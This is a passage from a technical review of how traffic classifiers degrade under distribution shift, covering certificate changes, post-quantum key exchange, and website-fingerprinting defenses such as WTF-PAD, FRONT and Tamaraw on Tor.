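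*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* shows that a model using only server addresses depends almost entirely on having seen the server before. On the same recording, sorted into 18 broad categories, a decision tree of this kind scored 77.2 percent macro-F1, but only 2.6 percent when every server in the test was new. The researchers' packet-based model fell less, from 78.1 to 58.8 percent.

### Have later studies confirmed the explanation?

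Two studies have confirmed the drop in accuracy but not its cause. In *FlowCLIP*, Choi (2026) trained a transformer on the first week of data to assign each flow one of 1,915 domain-name labels. Its accuracy was 81.38 percent in week 2, 70.30 percent in week 3 and 69.55 percent in week 4. Guan's transformer also got worse over the same weeks.

Choi also tested a much simpler method, which gives each flow the label of the most similar flow in the training data. Its score fell only from 71.17 to 69.11 percent between weeks 2 and 3, so the transformer's lead shrank from 10 points to about one. This fits the certificate explanation, because the simple method adds up the differences over all 30 packets, and a few dozen extra bytes in one packet would barely change the total. But Choi did not test what caused the transformer's drop, and many other small changes to the handshake would have had the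 same effect.

There is also some evidence that the drop came from a mismatch between training and test traffic. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, a model trained on traffic from both before and after the change scored 78.1 percent on held-out random flows and 78.0 percent on held-out whole days. One model can apparently learn both versions of Google's traffic. The 18 categories make this test easier, though, because confusing two Google services in the same category does not count as an error.

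One result from that study is harder to reconcile with a lasting change. When its researchers tried to predict which week each flow came from, they did no better than always guessing the most common week. A change in some of Google's flows may be too small to detect in a sample that weights all 18 categories equally.

Evidence from TLS traffic is weak. In *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025), Soukup, Plny and colleagues searched the year-long Czech TLS recording with a drift detector that gives more weight to the features a model uses most. They found drift every few months, mainly in the sizes of packets 1 and 4 and the direction of packet 4. They attribute the drift to certificate changes, but they cite the 2023 study as confirmation instead of testing this themselves.

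Their explanation fits packet 4, because a longer certificate can spill into an extra packet, so that the fourth packet comes from the server instead of the client. It does not fit packet 1, the ClientHello, which the client sends before it receives any certificate. Something must have changed on the client's side. Post-quantum key exchange has since caused such a change, because its keys are larger. *MFWDD* (Jančička, Soukup and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same detector, reported only the changes in packet 4 and did not name a cause.

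Luxemburk's group has returned to the subject but has not retested the cause. Hynek and colleagues repeated the certificate explanation and looked for similar events in the TLS recording, but they traced the drops there to other causes. *Universal Embedding Function for Traffic Classification via QUIC Domain Recognition Pretraining* (2025) mentions significant drift in the first two weeks of the QUIC data and sets up its experiments to avoid it.

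How often this happens is also unclear. Based on the eight size changes in the logs, Luxemburk's team suggests that such drops could occur more than twice a month. But they measured only one drop, and some size changes may do little harm, such as when the certificate returns to a length already in the model's training data. Four weeks of traffic was not enough to tell. *CESNET-QUICEXT-25*, a newer dataset, covers a year of QUIC traffic on the Czech network, so researchers could use it to compare a model's daily scores with the date of every change in the certificate's size.

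## What does post-quantum key exchange do to trained classifiers?

Firefox has a setting that turns post-quantum key exchange on and off, so researchers can test its effect on classifiers directly. That wasn't possible with Google's certificate change, because nobody could restore the old certificate to see whether the Czech classifiers recovered. Li and colleagues recorded traffic from the same websites with the setting on and off. The five classifiers they trained on the old exchange lost between 18 and 64 points of accuracy on the new one, and retraining recovered nearly all of the loss.

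In a TLS 1.3 handshake, the client and server exchange public values called key shares and use them to compute a shared secret. For years, most browsers did this with X25519, an elliptic-curve method with 32-byte key shares. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out the secret from those shares. None exists yet, but an eavesdropper can store traffic now and decrypt it later. Browsers have therefore added ML-KEM-768, a quantum-resistant method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardized in 2024. The combination, a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768, should stay secure as long as either method remains unbroken.

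The hybrid's key shares are much larger. Under the internet standard for the method, *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026), the client sends a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key and a 32-byte X25519 share, a total of 1,216 bytes. The server uses the public key to encrypt a fresh secret and returns the 1,088-byte result with its own 32-byte share, a total of 1,120 bytes.

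### One extra packet in each direction

The larger key share adds 1,184 bytes to a browser's ClientHello. A 500-byte message would grow to 1,684 bytes, which is too long for one TCP segment, so it would take two packets of 1,460 and 224 bytes. A browser that also offers the old key share, in case the server doesn't support the new one, adds about 36 bytes more. The tutorial's 253-byte ClientHello would grow to 1,437 bytes and just fit into one packet, but browsers list more options than the tutorial's client does.

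If the rest of the connection follows the "ping" example, the server's opening burst grows by 1,088 bytes, from 1,361 to 2,449, and also splits in two. Every later message stays the same.

| | Old exchange | New exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths with direction | +500, −1361, +80, +26, −478, −26 | +1460, +224, −1460, −989, +80, +26, −478, −26 |
| Directions | + − + + − − | + + − − + + − − |
| Running total | 500, −861, −781, −755, −1233, −1259 | 1460, 1684, 224, −765, −685, −659, −1137, −1163 |
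| Fifth packet | The server's session tickets | The client's last handshake message |

The running total ends only 96 bytes away from its old value because the growth in the two directions nearly cancels out. But its intermediate values, which CUMUL samples, are very different. CUMUL also uses summary statistics, some of which change a lot, such as the client's total, which nearly triples from 606 to 1,790 bytes.

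A model that reads only the first five packets used to receive the whole handshake, the "ping" and the tickets. With post-quantum key exchange, those five packets end before the client sends any application data. The second packet used to start with the ServerHello but now holds the tail of the ClientHello, which may be largely random key material. ET-BERT and YaTC both read five packets. If a model also counts the three packets that open a TCP connection, the two halves of the ClientHello fill the remaining two places, and the model receives no TLS data from the server.

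When a page load opens several connections, these changes occur in each one. Timing may also shift because both ends have more to compute and send, but how much it shifts depends on the devices and the network.

### The same 195 websites, with and without it

Li's team began with the 200 highest-ranked websites that supported the hybrid exchange and kept 195 of them. An automated Firefox in one location visited each site 120 times under each key exchange setting, alternating between the two so that changes in page content would affect both sets. The team read the ServerHello in every recording to confirm which exchange the connection had used. They used a tenth of the visits for testing, about 12 per site, or 2,340 for each exchange.

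The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Trained and tested on old | Trained and tested on new | Trained on old, tested on new | Trained on new, tested on old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUMUL | 77.31 | 76.56 | 19.19 | 27.78 |
| DF | 58.55 | 59.00 | 37.28 | 49.23 |
| Tik-Tok | 56.79 | 57.37 | 38.73 | 42.56 |
| ET-BERT | 93.16 | 93.32 | 62.55 | 60.43 |
| YaTC | 100.00 | 99.91 | 35.82 | 97.09 |

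For CUMUL, the identity splits the drop from old to new traffic like this:

77.31 − 19.19 = (77.31 − 76.56) + (76.56 − 19.19)

58.12 = 0.75 + 57.37

So 0.75 points come from loss of information and 57.37 from mismatch. The 0.75 may be chance, since 2,340 test visits are too few to measure such a small difference reliably. The pattern is the same for the other four models, with between −0.58 and 0.09 points from loss of information and between 18.6 and 64.1 from mismatch.

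Matched accuracy poorly predicted which model would stay accurate on new traffic. CUMUL beat DF by 19 points on old traffic but trailed it by 18 on new traffic. Li's team had also suggested that pre-training on large amounts of traffic might make byte-reading models more robust. ET-BERT transferred best from old to new traffic, but YaTC, which had similar pre-training, lost more accuracy than any other model.

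A model trained today on only the new exchange will still have to classify traffic from older phones, appliances and servers that use the old one. As the last column shows, CUMUL got only 27.78 percent of that traffic right. An obvious remedy is to train on both kinds. Li's team did not try this, but when Smith's team mixed TCP and QUIC in training, most of their classifiers lost only a few points of precision.

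An operator could also train one model for each key exchange and send each connection to the matching model. Mallick, Nita-Rotaru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Classifying Implementations of Cryptographic Primitives and Protocols that Use Post-Quantum Algorithms* that anyone on the path can tell which exchange a connection uses, because the key shares travel unencrypted. ECH can hide the client's real share, but the server's stays readable. This makes the drift unusually easy to handle compared with, for example, a change to an app's page layout, which can't be read directly from a packet.

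### What happens while both are in use?

Li's team also tested the old models on mixtures in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the visits used the new exchange. For four of the five models, accuracy fell steadily as that share rose.

We could have predicted this without an experiment. If a model judges each visit separately, its accuracy on a mixture is just the weighted average of its accuracy on the two kinds of visit. With α for the share of visits that use the new exchange:

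A(α) = (1 − α) × A(old→old) + α × A(old→new)

A version of DF that reads packet lengths should by this formula score 72.17 percent on the 20 percent mixture, and it scored 72.05.

YaTC doesn't fit the formula. It scored 100 percent on a test with no new visits, 61.66 percent with 40 percent new visits, 72.52 percent with 80 percent, and 35.82 percent when every visit was new. The formula predicts 74.3 and 48.7 percent for the two mixtures. Since YaTC made no mistakes on the old visits, its scores imply that it recognized about 4 percent of the new visits in the first mixture, 66 percent in the second, and 36 percent when every visit was new.

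Li and colleagues conclude that an intermediate mixture need not give an intermediate result, but a fixed model should classify a visit the same way regardless of what else is in the test set. Without an error, only a very unbalanced choice of test visits could produce these numbers, which is hard to believe with 195 sites. It seems more likely that the preparation or scoring of YaTC's data differed between tests. If so, its other scores, including the 35.82, are also less reliable.

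### Which features suffer most?

To compare features, Li and colleagues kept DF's design fixed and changed only its input. They trained each version on the old exchange.

| Input to DF | Old traffic | New traffic | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | 58.55 | 37.28 | 21.27 |
| Lengths | 79.44 | 43.10 | 36.34 |
| Gaps between packets | 55.60 | 37.66 | 17.94 |
| Directions and lengths | 80.26 | 41.86 | 38.40 |
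| All three | 79.83 | 38.99 | 40.84 |

Packet lengths were the best single feature on both kinds of traffic, but their lead over directions shrank from 21 points to 6. The smaller lead makes sense because the new exchange changes lengths directly but changes the other two features mainly by adding packets. Combining features gained less than a point on old traffic and lowered scores on new traffic, where the model with all three inputs scored 4 points below the one with lengths alone. With the extra inputs, the model may have memorized more details of the old exchange.

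Li's team reported accuracy for training and testing on the new key exchange only for the version that reads packet directions, so it is uncertain how much of the other losses came from a mismatch between training and test traffic. Mismatch probably explains those losses too, since CUMUL also depends on packet lengths and recovered fully after retraining.

The 21 points lost by the direction-only model are harder to explain. In the worked example, a connection gains two packets near its start, which shifts every later packet by two places. A convolutional network should handle that reasonably well. Repeating the change in every connection of a page load would do more damage, but part of the loss might come from comparing two separate recordings, as with Taylor's phone apps. Alternating the two settings should have kept this effect small in Li's data, and a second, separate set of visits with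 the old exchange would have measured it.

### How far do these results carry?

YaTC transferred almost perfectly from new traffic to old but very badly from old to new, and Li's team does not establish why. Its five-packet window may explain the difference. The new exchange pushes some later packets outside the window, so a model trained on new traffic has to rely on bytes near the beginning of the connection, which old traffic also contains. A model trained on old traffic can rely on later packets that are missing from the window in new traffic. But ET-BERT also has a five-packet window, and it did slightly better from old to new than from new to old. Blanking out one packet at a time in both kinds of traffic could test this explanation.

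A perfect score across 195 websites also suggests that the classifier used a shortcut. It may have relied on the server's name, which appears in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field. The team's list of excluded information includes certificate contents, web addresses and DNS traffic, but not the SNI.

The weak scores of DF and Tik-Tok are a different problem. DF reached an F1 score of 96.7 percent at the Tor guard, but here it identified only 59 percent of visits even when nothing had changed, partly because it ignores packet lengths, which carry a lot of information outside Tor. Tik-Tok's score is harder to explain. Li's team lists its inputs as length, direction and timing, but DF with those same inputs scored 23 points higher, so Tik-Tok may have been missing a feature or poorly trained. DF's low starting score also limits how far it can fall. Its drop of 21 points is much smaller than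 CUMUL's 58, but it is more than a third of DF's original score.

Without YaTC, the losses still range from 18 to 58 points, and the worked example shows why there should be a loss. Its size on a live network is much less certain, because the test was a closed world with one browser in one place. Other programs send ClientHellos of different sizes, some of which would have needed two packets even without post-quantum key exchange.

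The team also recorded only TCP traffic. In QUIC, a 1,684-byte ClientHello needs a second datagram on an ordinary link, so the inputs to QUIC classifiers have probably shifted too.

### How much traffic has already changed?

Most browser traffic had switched to hybrid post-quantum key exchange before Li's paper appeared in August 2026. The team scanned 2,060 popular websites and found that 50.3 percent chose the hybrid exchange, 38.6 percent used TLS 1.3 with the old one, and 9.8 percent still used TLS 1.2.

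Cloudflare's figures count connections to its own network, where it has enabled the hybrid exchange for every site. At the start of 2025, 29 percent of human web traffic there used post-quantum encryption (InfoQ, 2025). The share passed half that October (Cloudflare, *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*, 2025) and had reached 73 percent by December 2026 (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026). Both ends have to support the exchange, so much of the rise must have come from people updating their browsers. Chrome and Edge support it from version 131 and Firefox from version 132 (Cloudflare Radar, *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*).

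Suppose 73 percent of the visits on some network now use the new key exchange and the operator never retrained its models. The weighted average accuracy would be 35 percent for the old CUMUL model and 71 percent for the old ET-BERT. This estimate covers only the key exchange. In practice, the models would also have decayed for other reasons, and an operator would have noticed long before that point.

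Some switches to post-quantum key exchange are less gradual than those made through browser updates. In September 2026, Cloudflare announced in *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) that it now tests which key exchanges its customers' servers support and prefers a post-quantum one where possible. The program covers 45 billion connections a day between Cloudflare and those servers. Anyone classifying that traffic could have seen a large part of it change on Cloudflare's schedule.

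The rest will probably move faster after the first week of December 2026. On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the advisory also tells them to move their TLS services to TLS 1.3. For a service still on TLS 1.2, a classifier's input would then change in two ways at once, because the key exchange changes and the certificate becomes encrypted. Eight large technology companies backed the government's call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), and Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for a complete migration from 2029 to 2027.

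Three days later, on December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that explained part of the urgency. The companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

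Key shares may change size again. Also that week, Anthropic published separate mathematical results that somewhat weaken the theory behind ML-KEM. They pose no practical danger. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimates that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and more time than the galaxy will last. Cautious operators could still choose larger keys, and the standard by Kwiatkowski and colleagues already includes a version for high-security environments, with key shares of 1,665 bytes in each direction. With these key shares, the ClientHello in the worked example would still take two packets but the server's opening burst would take three, so a model recently retrained on X25519MLKEM768 would face another shift.

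### Post-quantum signatures come next

Post-quantum key exchange keeps a connection secret, but GeekRadar notes that servers still prove their identity with older signatures and certificates. Replacing those signatures and certificates could change the handshake more than the new key exchange did. ML-DSA-44, a standardized post-quantum signature method, produces 2,420-byte signatures (Cloudflare, *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it*).

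The server in the "ping" example sends two signatures, its certificate issuer's and its own. If both are 256-byte RSA signatures, replacing them with ML-DSA-44 adds 4,328 bytes. On top of the new key exchange, the server's opening burst grows to 6,777 bytes and takes five packets, four of them full:

+1460, +224, −1460, −1460, −1460, −1460, −937, +80, +26, −478, −26

Larger public keys and a longer certificate chain would lengthen the server's burst further. A five-packet window now contains the two halves of the ClientHello and three full-size packets from the server. Those three lengths would be identical for every website with a burst this long. A model that reads only the lengths of the first five packets would lose information that retraining could not recover without a longer window. A model that reads the whole flow could still use the packets that carry the page.

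Browsers and hosting companies want to avoid such large handshakes because they slow connections. Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) proposes Merkle Tree Certificates, in which the issuer signs a large batch of certificates once and each server sends a short proof that its certificate belongs to the batch. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue these certificates by the end of March 2027.

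They would avoid most of the extra packets but might also remove a feature that helps classifiers tell sites apart. Today, sites' handshakes differ partly in the length of their certificate chains, which varies with the issuer. Proofs from the same batch should all be about the same length. Models that rely on certificate size, as the Czech network's convolutional model apparently did, could then permanently lose some accuracy.

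Li and colleagues expect the migrations to post-quantum key exchange and post-quantum signatures to interact, because a few extra bytes have no effect until they push a message into another packet. New signatures could therefore add to the damage from the new key exchange or partly mask it. Li and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies the key exchange and the signatures independently. Merkle Tree Certificates would be worth including as a third kind of authentication.

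## How does deliberate obfuscation affect classifiers, before and after retraining?

Obfuscation deliberately disguises traffic by padding packets, delaying them, adding dummy packets, splitting traffic over several paths or sending it through a tunnel. A classifier trained on unobfuscated traffic can do badly on any of these. After retraining, some classifiers recover almost completely, while others are still wrong most of the time. How well a classifier recovers depends mainly on whether the obfuscation makes different sites look the same or only makes each site's traffic more varied.

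Most of the evidence comes from website fingerprinting on Tor, where researchers call these methods defenses.

### What obfuscation does to a trace

| Method | Lengths | Directions | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Packets grow, and different lengths become equal | No change | Almost no change |
| Delay | No change | Incoming and outgoing packets may swap places | Gaps grow |
| Dummy packets | Extra entries appear | Extra entries push later packets back | Dummies fill some of the gaps |
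| Splitting | Each path carries only some of the packets | Parts of the sequence are missing | Gaps grow on each path |
| Tunneling | Every packet gains a header, or travels in equal cells | The user's connections mix | The detour adds delay |

The "ping" connection shows how much overhead padding and dummy packets add. Its six packets carry 2,224 bytes. If the data travels in 512-byte cells, roughly as on Tor, the server's 1,361-byte burst fills three cells and every other packet fills one. This ignores the few bytes each cell needs for its header. Parentheses in the table mark dummy cells, which an observer can't tell from real ones.

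| Version | What the observer sees | Bytes | Overhead in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +253, −1361, +80, +26, −478, −26 | 2,224 | None |
| Padded into cells | + − − − + + − − | 4,096 | 1,872 (84%) |
| With three dummy cells | + − (−) − − + (+) + − − (−) | 5,632 | 3,408 (153%) |
| The same page, loaded again | + (+) − − − (−) + + − (+) − | 5,632 | 3,408 (153%) |
| Constant rate | Ten cells each way at fixed intervals | 10,240 | 8,016 (360%) |

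Padding makes some sites look identical. A server whose opening burst is 1,200 bytes long also needs three cells, so the observer can no longer tell the two servers apart by that burst. The dummy cells turn one page into many possible traces, but the eight real cells remain in their original order. Constant-rate sending hides the order as well, and every page that finishes within ten cells each way produces the same trace. It also slows the page down, because a real cell has to wait for the next scheduled send.

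Researchers report a defense's data overhead (extra bytes relative to real ones) and time overhead (extra loading time), but they don't all average overhead the same way. In *WFDefProxy*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) average the overheads of individual pages. In *Lightening the Load*, Khajavi and Wang (2025) divide all the dummy packets in a dataset by all the real ones. If a defense adds 20 dummy packets to a page of 10 packets and 20 to a page of 90, the first method gives 111 percent and the second gives 40 percent.

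### Three tests of a defense

"Accuracy under a defense" can refer to any of three measurements.

| Training traffic | Test traffic | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Obfuscated | How an old model does before anyone responds |
| Obfuscated | Obfuscated in the same way | How much this model can still learn from the traffic |
| Obfuscated in one setting | Obfuscated in another setting, version or network | How well the retrained model copes when conditions change |

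Testing a model trained on plain traffic against obfuscated traffic overstates the protection, because some of the accuracy loss comes from the mismatch between training and test data. An attacker can remove that mismatch just by installing the same defense, visiting the sites and training on the recorded traffic. Gong and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defense and its settings, since anyone watching the user's line could work them out. The same test would make post-quantum key exchange look like an excellent defense, even though retraining undoes nearly all of its effect.

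In an example with real obfuscation, Shadbeh's team added random delays to test visits on Tor. The delays severely degraded RF's performance but barely affected DF's, so most of the information must have remained in the traffic.

Adversarial perturbations, changes designed to mislead a trained model, give a similar result. Bahramali, Bozorgi and Houmansadr (2023), in *Realistic Website Fingerprinting By Augmenting Network Traces*, tested one such defense with ten labeled samples. DF's accuracy fell by 52.3 percent, while that of their own model, NetCLR, fell by 4.9 percent. They had already trained NetCLR on visits in which they changed, inserted or merged bursts of cells. Because NetCLR kept nearly all its accuracy, DF's loss can't be mainly due to missing information.

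### How WTF-PAD failed and Walkie-Talkie held, for a while

Training on the defended traffic removes that problem, but the score still depends on the model. In *Deep Fingerprinting*, which introduced DF, Sirinam, Imani and colleagues (2018) retrained several attacks on Tor traffic under four defenses. WTF-PAD fills unusually long gaps between bursts with dummy packets. Walkie-Talkie makes the browser and server take turns sending, then pads pairs of sites so that both produce the same sequence of bursts. BuFLO and Tamaraw send at constant rates. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give accuracy.

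| Defense | Data overhead | Time overhead | k-NN | k-FP | DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 98.3 |
| WTF-PAD | 64 | 0 | 16.0 | 69.0 | 90.7 |
| Walkie-Talkie | 31 | 34 | 20.2 | 7.0 | 49.7 |
| BuFLO | 246 | 137 | 10.4 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| Tamaraw | 328 | 242 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 11.8 |

DF's results show that WTF-PAD removed hardly any information, even though it performed slightly better than Walkie-Talkie against k-NN, an older attack that compares each visit with its nearest neighbors. Sirinam and colleagues explain that the padding disrupts some patterns at random and leaves others alone, and that DF's filters can find a surviving pattern wherever it occurs in the trace. They also had more visits per site than earlier studies, which partly explains why k-FP reached 69 percent, compared with 30 percent in the original k-FP study, which tested its own version of this kind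 of padding.

Walkie-Talkie did remove information. DF's 49.7 percent accuracy is close to what random guessing between two paired sites would give, and the correct site was among its top two predictions 98.4 percent of the time. The defense depends on the pairing being mutual. When the browser picked a random partner for each visit, DF's accuracy rose to 87.2 percent.

Later attacks have done much better. Khajavi and Wang list 93.9 percent for RF as the strongest published result against Walkie-Talkie. RF can exceed the defense's 50 percent limit because that limit covers only the main features that earlier attacks used. RF may use timing differences that remain after the burst sizes match.

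Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result in *Beyond a Single Perspective*. They applied WTF-PAD, Walkie-Talkie or FRONT, a newer padding defense, to each visit with equal probability. After training on the mixture, RF identified 95.8 percent of the visits. It must have identified at least about 87 percent of the Walkie-Talkie visits, even if it made no mistakes on the other two defenses. That minimum is also close to DF's score without mutual pairing, so the team's version of Walkie-Talkie may have lacked mutual pairing.

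### Random padding against better attacks

FRONT adds dummy packets without delaying real ones. For each page load, both ends randomly choose how many dummies to send and when to send them, mostly in the first few seconds. In Gong and colleagues' implementation, each end could schedule up to 3,000 dummies.

Gong's team ran FRONT and Tamaraw on the live Tor network, whereas most earlier studies simulated defenses by editing recorded traffic. They collected 100 visits to each of 100 pages under each defense and retrained the attacks. The DF attack's accuracy was 98.3 percent without a defense, 62.6 percent under FRONT and 17.2 percent under Tamaraw. FRONT increased data volume by 68 percent and time by 2 percent, while Tamaraw increased them by 142 and 30 percent. In earlier simulations, Tamaraw's time overhead was between 51 and 242 percent, so constant-rate defenses like Tamaraw may slow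 browsing less than people had assumed.

FRONT still looked strong against a small network in 2026. *Local Order Matters* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained the network on 350 visits to each of 95 sites, using only the directions of the first 5,000 cells in each visit. It reached 94.1 percent on undefended traffic and 54.2 percent under FRONT. A random forest on hand-designed features fell further, from 92.3 to 38.5 percent.

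They then shuffled the cells within each FRONT visit and retrained. Shuffling didn't change the numbers of incoming and outgoing cells, but accuracy fell to 7.6 percent, so the network had relied mostly on the order of the cells. A real defense can't shuffle traffic this freely, because a server can't answer a request before it arrives.

The network was also less accurate on shorter inputs. It scored 54.6 percent in a single run with 5,000 cells, 41.7 with 2,000 and 27.6 with 1,000. FRONT puts most of its dummies near the start, so it should lower accuracy most when a classifier sees only the beginning of the traffic. But a shorter input would probably lower accuracy on plain traffic too, and Xu and colleagues report the comparison only for FRONT.

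Much of the remaining loss disappears when the attacker uses timing. In the mixture of three defenses, models that use only packet directions scored between 32 and 70 percent. Two that also use timing scored 89 and 90 percent, and three that combine features, for instance by counting packets in fixed time windows, scored about 95 or 96 percent. Deng, Chen and colleagues explain that dummy packets badly disrupt the sequence of directions but barely affect the times of the real packets. Under the identity, the 40 points that Xu's network lost would count as loss of information, but much of that information was in the timing, which the network never received.

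### How much training data does the attacker need?

The work of retraining depends on how many labeled visits the attacker has to record under the defense. In *SCSM*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared attacks given only ten such visits to each of 95 sites. Some of these attacks, including their own model, were also pre-trained on unlabeled, undefended traffic. The table's right-hand column gives the highest macro-F1 any of these attacks reached. The middle column gives the accuracies that Khajavi and Wang collected from earlier papers, which generally used far more training data.

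| Defense | Strongest published attack | Best attack with ten visits per site |
|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | 96.6 | 77.4 |
| FRONT | 95.9 | 62.5 |
| RegulaTor | 67.4 | 30.1 |
| Palette | 36.4 | 11.0 |
| Tamaraw | 25.3 | 7.4 |

RegulaTor smooths surges of traffic without forcing everything to a constant rate. Palette groups websites and shapes their traffic so that all the sites in a group look alike.

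Without a defense, ten visits per site were enough for a macro-F1 of 90.8 percent. WTF-PAD and FRONT therefore substantially reduce accuracy for an attacker with little data, but more data and a suitable model can mostly restore it. Against Palette and Tamaraw, even the strongest published attack is wrong most of the time. The two columns come from different studies, so some of the gap between them may reflect different models or defense settings. RegulaTor is the hardest to judge, because the 67 percent score against it is too high for reliable protection and a better attack could raise it.

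Computing power is a much smaller obstacle. DF took about an hour to train on a graphics card in 2018, and Xu's network trains on four processor threads.

### Why constant-rate sending limits every classifier

Better models have helped little against Tamaraw, which sends cells at a fixed rate in each direction and fills in with dummy cells when there is no data to send. It then continues until the number of cells reaches a multiple of some number L. Rahman, Sirinam and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tik-Tok* that fixed rates hide bursts and gaps completely. A classifier can use only the total length, rounded up to a multiple of L.

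Khajavi and Wang turn this into a limit on accuracy. Take a defended trace f′ and collect all the visits that the defense would turn into f′. They are now identical, so the best any classifier can do is name the site that supplied the most of them:

best possible accuracy on f′ = (visits from the most common site) / (all visits that produce f′)

Averaging over all the traces gives the limit on a classifier's accuracy against the whole defense. Suppose 60 of 100 visits are padded to 1,000 cells, and 12 of those are to the most common site in the group. The other 40 are padded to 2,000 cells, and 20 of those are to one site. All the visits in a group give the classifier exactly the same input, so the best it can do is guess the group's most common site, which gets 12 + 20 = 32 of the 100 visits right. A larger network or more training visits would not raise this limit.

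This is a loss of information in the strict sense, because the calculation covers every possible model. Random padding offers no such guarantee. It produces a different trace on each visit, and a model with enough examples can learn to separate two sites as long as they rarely produce the same trace.

The limit is higher for sets of sites whose page lengths vary a lot, and lower when L is larger. *p-FP* (2017) reports accuracies between 17 and 35 percent for convolutional networks against Tamaraw, well above DF's 11.8 percent a year later. For a list of 100 sites, 17 percent is 17 times the accuracy of random guessing.

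Tamaraw's main drawback is its overhead, which Khajavi and Wang reduce in a version called Adaptive Tamaraw. Every page starts at the same conservative rates. Once a built-in classifier recognizes which group of similar traffic patterns the page belongs to, the defense switches to rates that add less overhead and are shared by the whole group. With at least seven patterns per group and L = 100, average data overhead fell from 158 to 144 percent and time overhead from 83 to 74 percent. In four settings, the best retrained attack reached 33 to 40 percent accuracy, always two to five points below the calculated limit. The limit therefore held, but users should expect attacks to reach roughly that accuracy.

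Adaptive Tamaraw contains a trained model, so it can suffer from distribution shift itself. With extra loading time capped at 10 percent, ordinary Tamaraw needed 279 percent more data. The adaptive version needed 227 percent more for pages it had trained on and 277 percent more for pages it had never seen, so nearly all the savings disappeared on unseen pages. It still protected those pages, limiting attack accuracy to at most 31 percent, which was lower than the limit for familiar pages.

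### When the obfuscated traffic changes again

A retrained model can fail if the network, browser or route changes. RF, the strongest published attack on WTF-PAD, RegulaTor and Palette, handles dummy packets well, but it failed when Shadbeh's team moved the client to another country. Scores against defenses may therefore overstate how well an attack would work for someone who records training visits on a very different connection from the victim's.

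A few new labeled visits can help a model adapt to some of these changes. Deng, Zhao and colleagues pre-trained their model on undefended Tor traffic that entered through a guard relay in Chicago, then gave it ten labeled visits per site from each new setting. The model averaged 96.6 percent accuracy with guards in four other cities. It reached only 69.9 percent when the browser changed from Tor Browser to Chrome, though every other attack tested did worse.

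Splitting traffic protects against an observer who sees only one path but, as with Conflux, not against one on the user's own line. Deng's team tested three ways of splitting Tor traffic with a defense called TrafficSliver, again retraining on ten visits per site. Macro-F1 reached 81.2 percent when the paths took turns, 59.6 percent when incoming and outgoing traffic took different paths, and 17.0 percent when batches of varying size went along randomly weighted paths. When paths take turns, each carries a thinned-out copy of the whole page load, whereas with random batches each path carries different pieces of it each time.

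Defenses also depend on assumptions about how people browse. In a study of human browsing, Song, Mekala and colleagues tested defenses on continuous traffic cut into blocks regardless of where a page began, according to Lantern's summary. The classifier's accuracy was 76.0 percent without a defense, 70.6 percent with FRONT, 64.7 percent with Palette and 59.2 percent with TrafficSliver. According to the summary, all three defenses assume clean boundaries between page loads. FRONT, for example, pads mainly the first seconds of a page, so a block from the middle of a long video may contain hardly any dummy packets.

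### VPNs as a distribution shift

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts everything between the user and the VPN company's server. An observer on the user's line sees one long flow to one address, without the SNI or the addresses of the sites. Suppose the tunnel adds 60 bytes to every packet. The "ping" connection then becomes:

+313, −1421, +140, +86, −538, −86

The overhead is only 360 bytes, or 16 percent. The six lengths no longer match the training data, but packets that had different lengths before still differ in length. A model trained on plain traffic could therefore fail completely, while a retrained one should recover completely. Some information may still be lost when connections mix, for example if a backup is running while the user opens a web page.

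Song, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Seamless Website Fingerprinting in Multiple Environments*, trained a convolutional network to identify which websites VPN users visited. The network used all the traffic a site generates, including advertisements and video, and was over 90 percent accurate, so the VPN evidently left enough information to identify the sites. Accuracy fell significantly when the training data came from too narrow a range of locations, network speeds and computers.

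VPN traffic may be harder for a network operator to classify than for an attacker. An attacker who wants to recognize a few dozen sites can subscribe to the same VPN and record labeled visits. An operator who labels training data by SNI gets no labels for traffic inside the tunnel, which is the same problem that ECH causes.

### Lasting protection, or a price the attacker can pay?

The history of WTF-PAD and FRONT suggests that obfuscation mostly makes more work for the attacker. Each defense looked effective until somebody trained a better model on the defended traffic. Ten visits to each of 95 sites is a small crawl of 950 page loads, and an organization with a few servers could collect even several hundred visits per site. The attacker has to repeat the crawl as pages change, but would have to do that without a defense too.

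However, even an imperfect defense can protect people from broad surveillance. In Gong's open-world test, nine in ten visits were to pages not on the attacker's list. FRONT lowered DF's recall from 97.7 to 42.8 percent and its precision from 94.6 to 56.6 percent. If there were 100 other visits for each visit to a listed page, the formula for precision gives about 66 percent without FRONT and 14 percent with it, so six out of seven alarms would be false with FRONT. Newer attacks would do better than DF, but they too would lose precision as visits to listed pages became rarer.

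Tamaraw and similar defenses offer the best case for lasting protection because they limit accuracy however good the attacker's model is. But they add data and delay to every page. At the overhead Gong measured, a 2-megabyte page grows to 4.8 megabytes and takes 30 percent longer to load. On Tor, volunteer-run relays carry the extra data.

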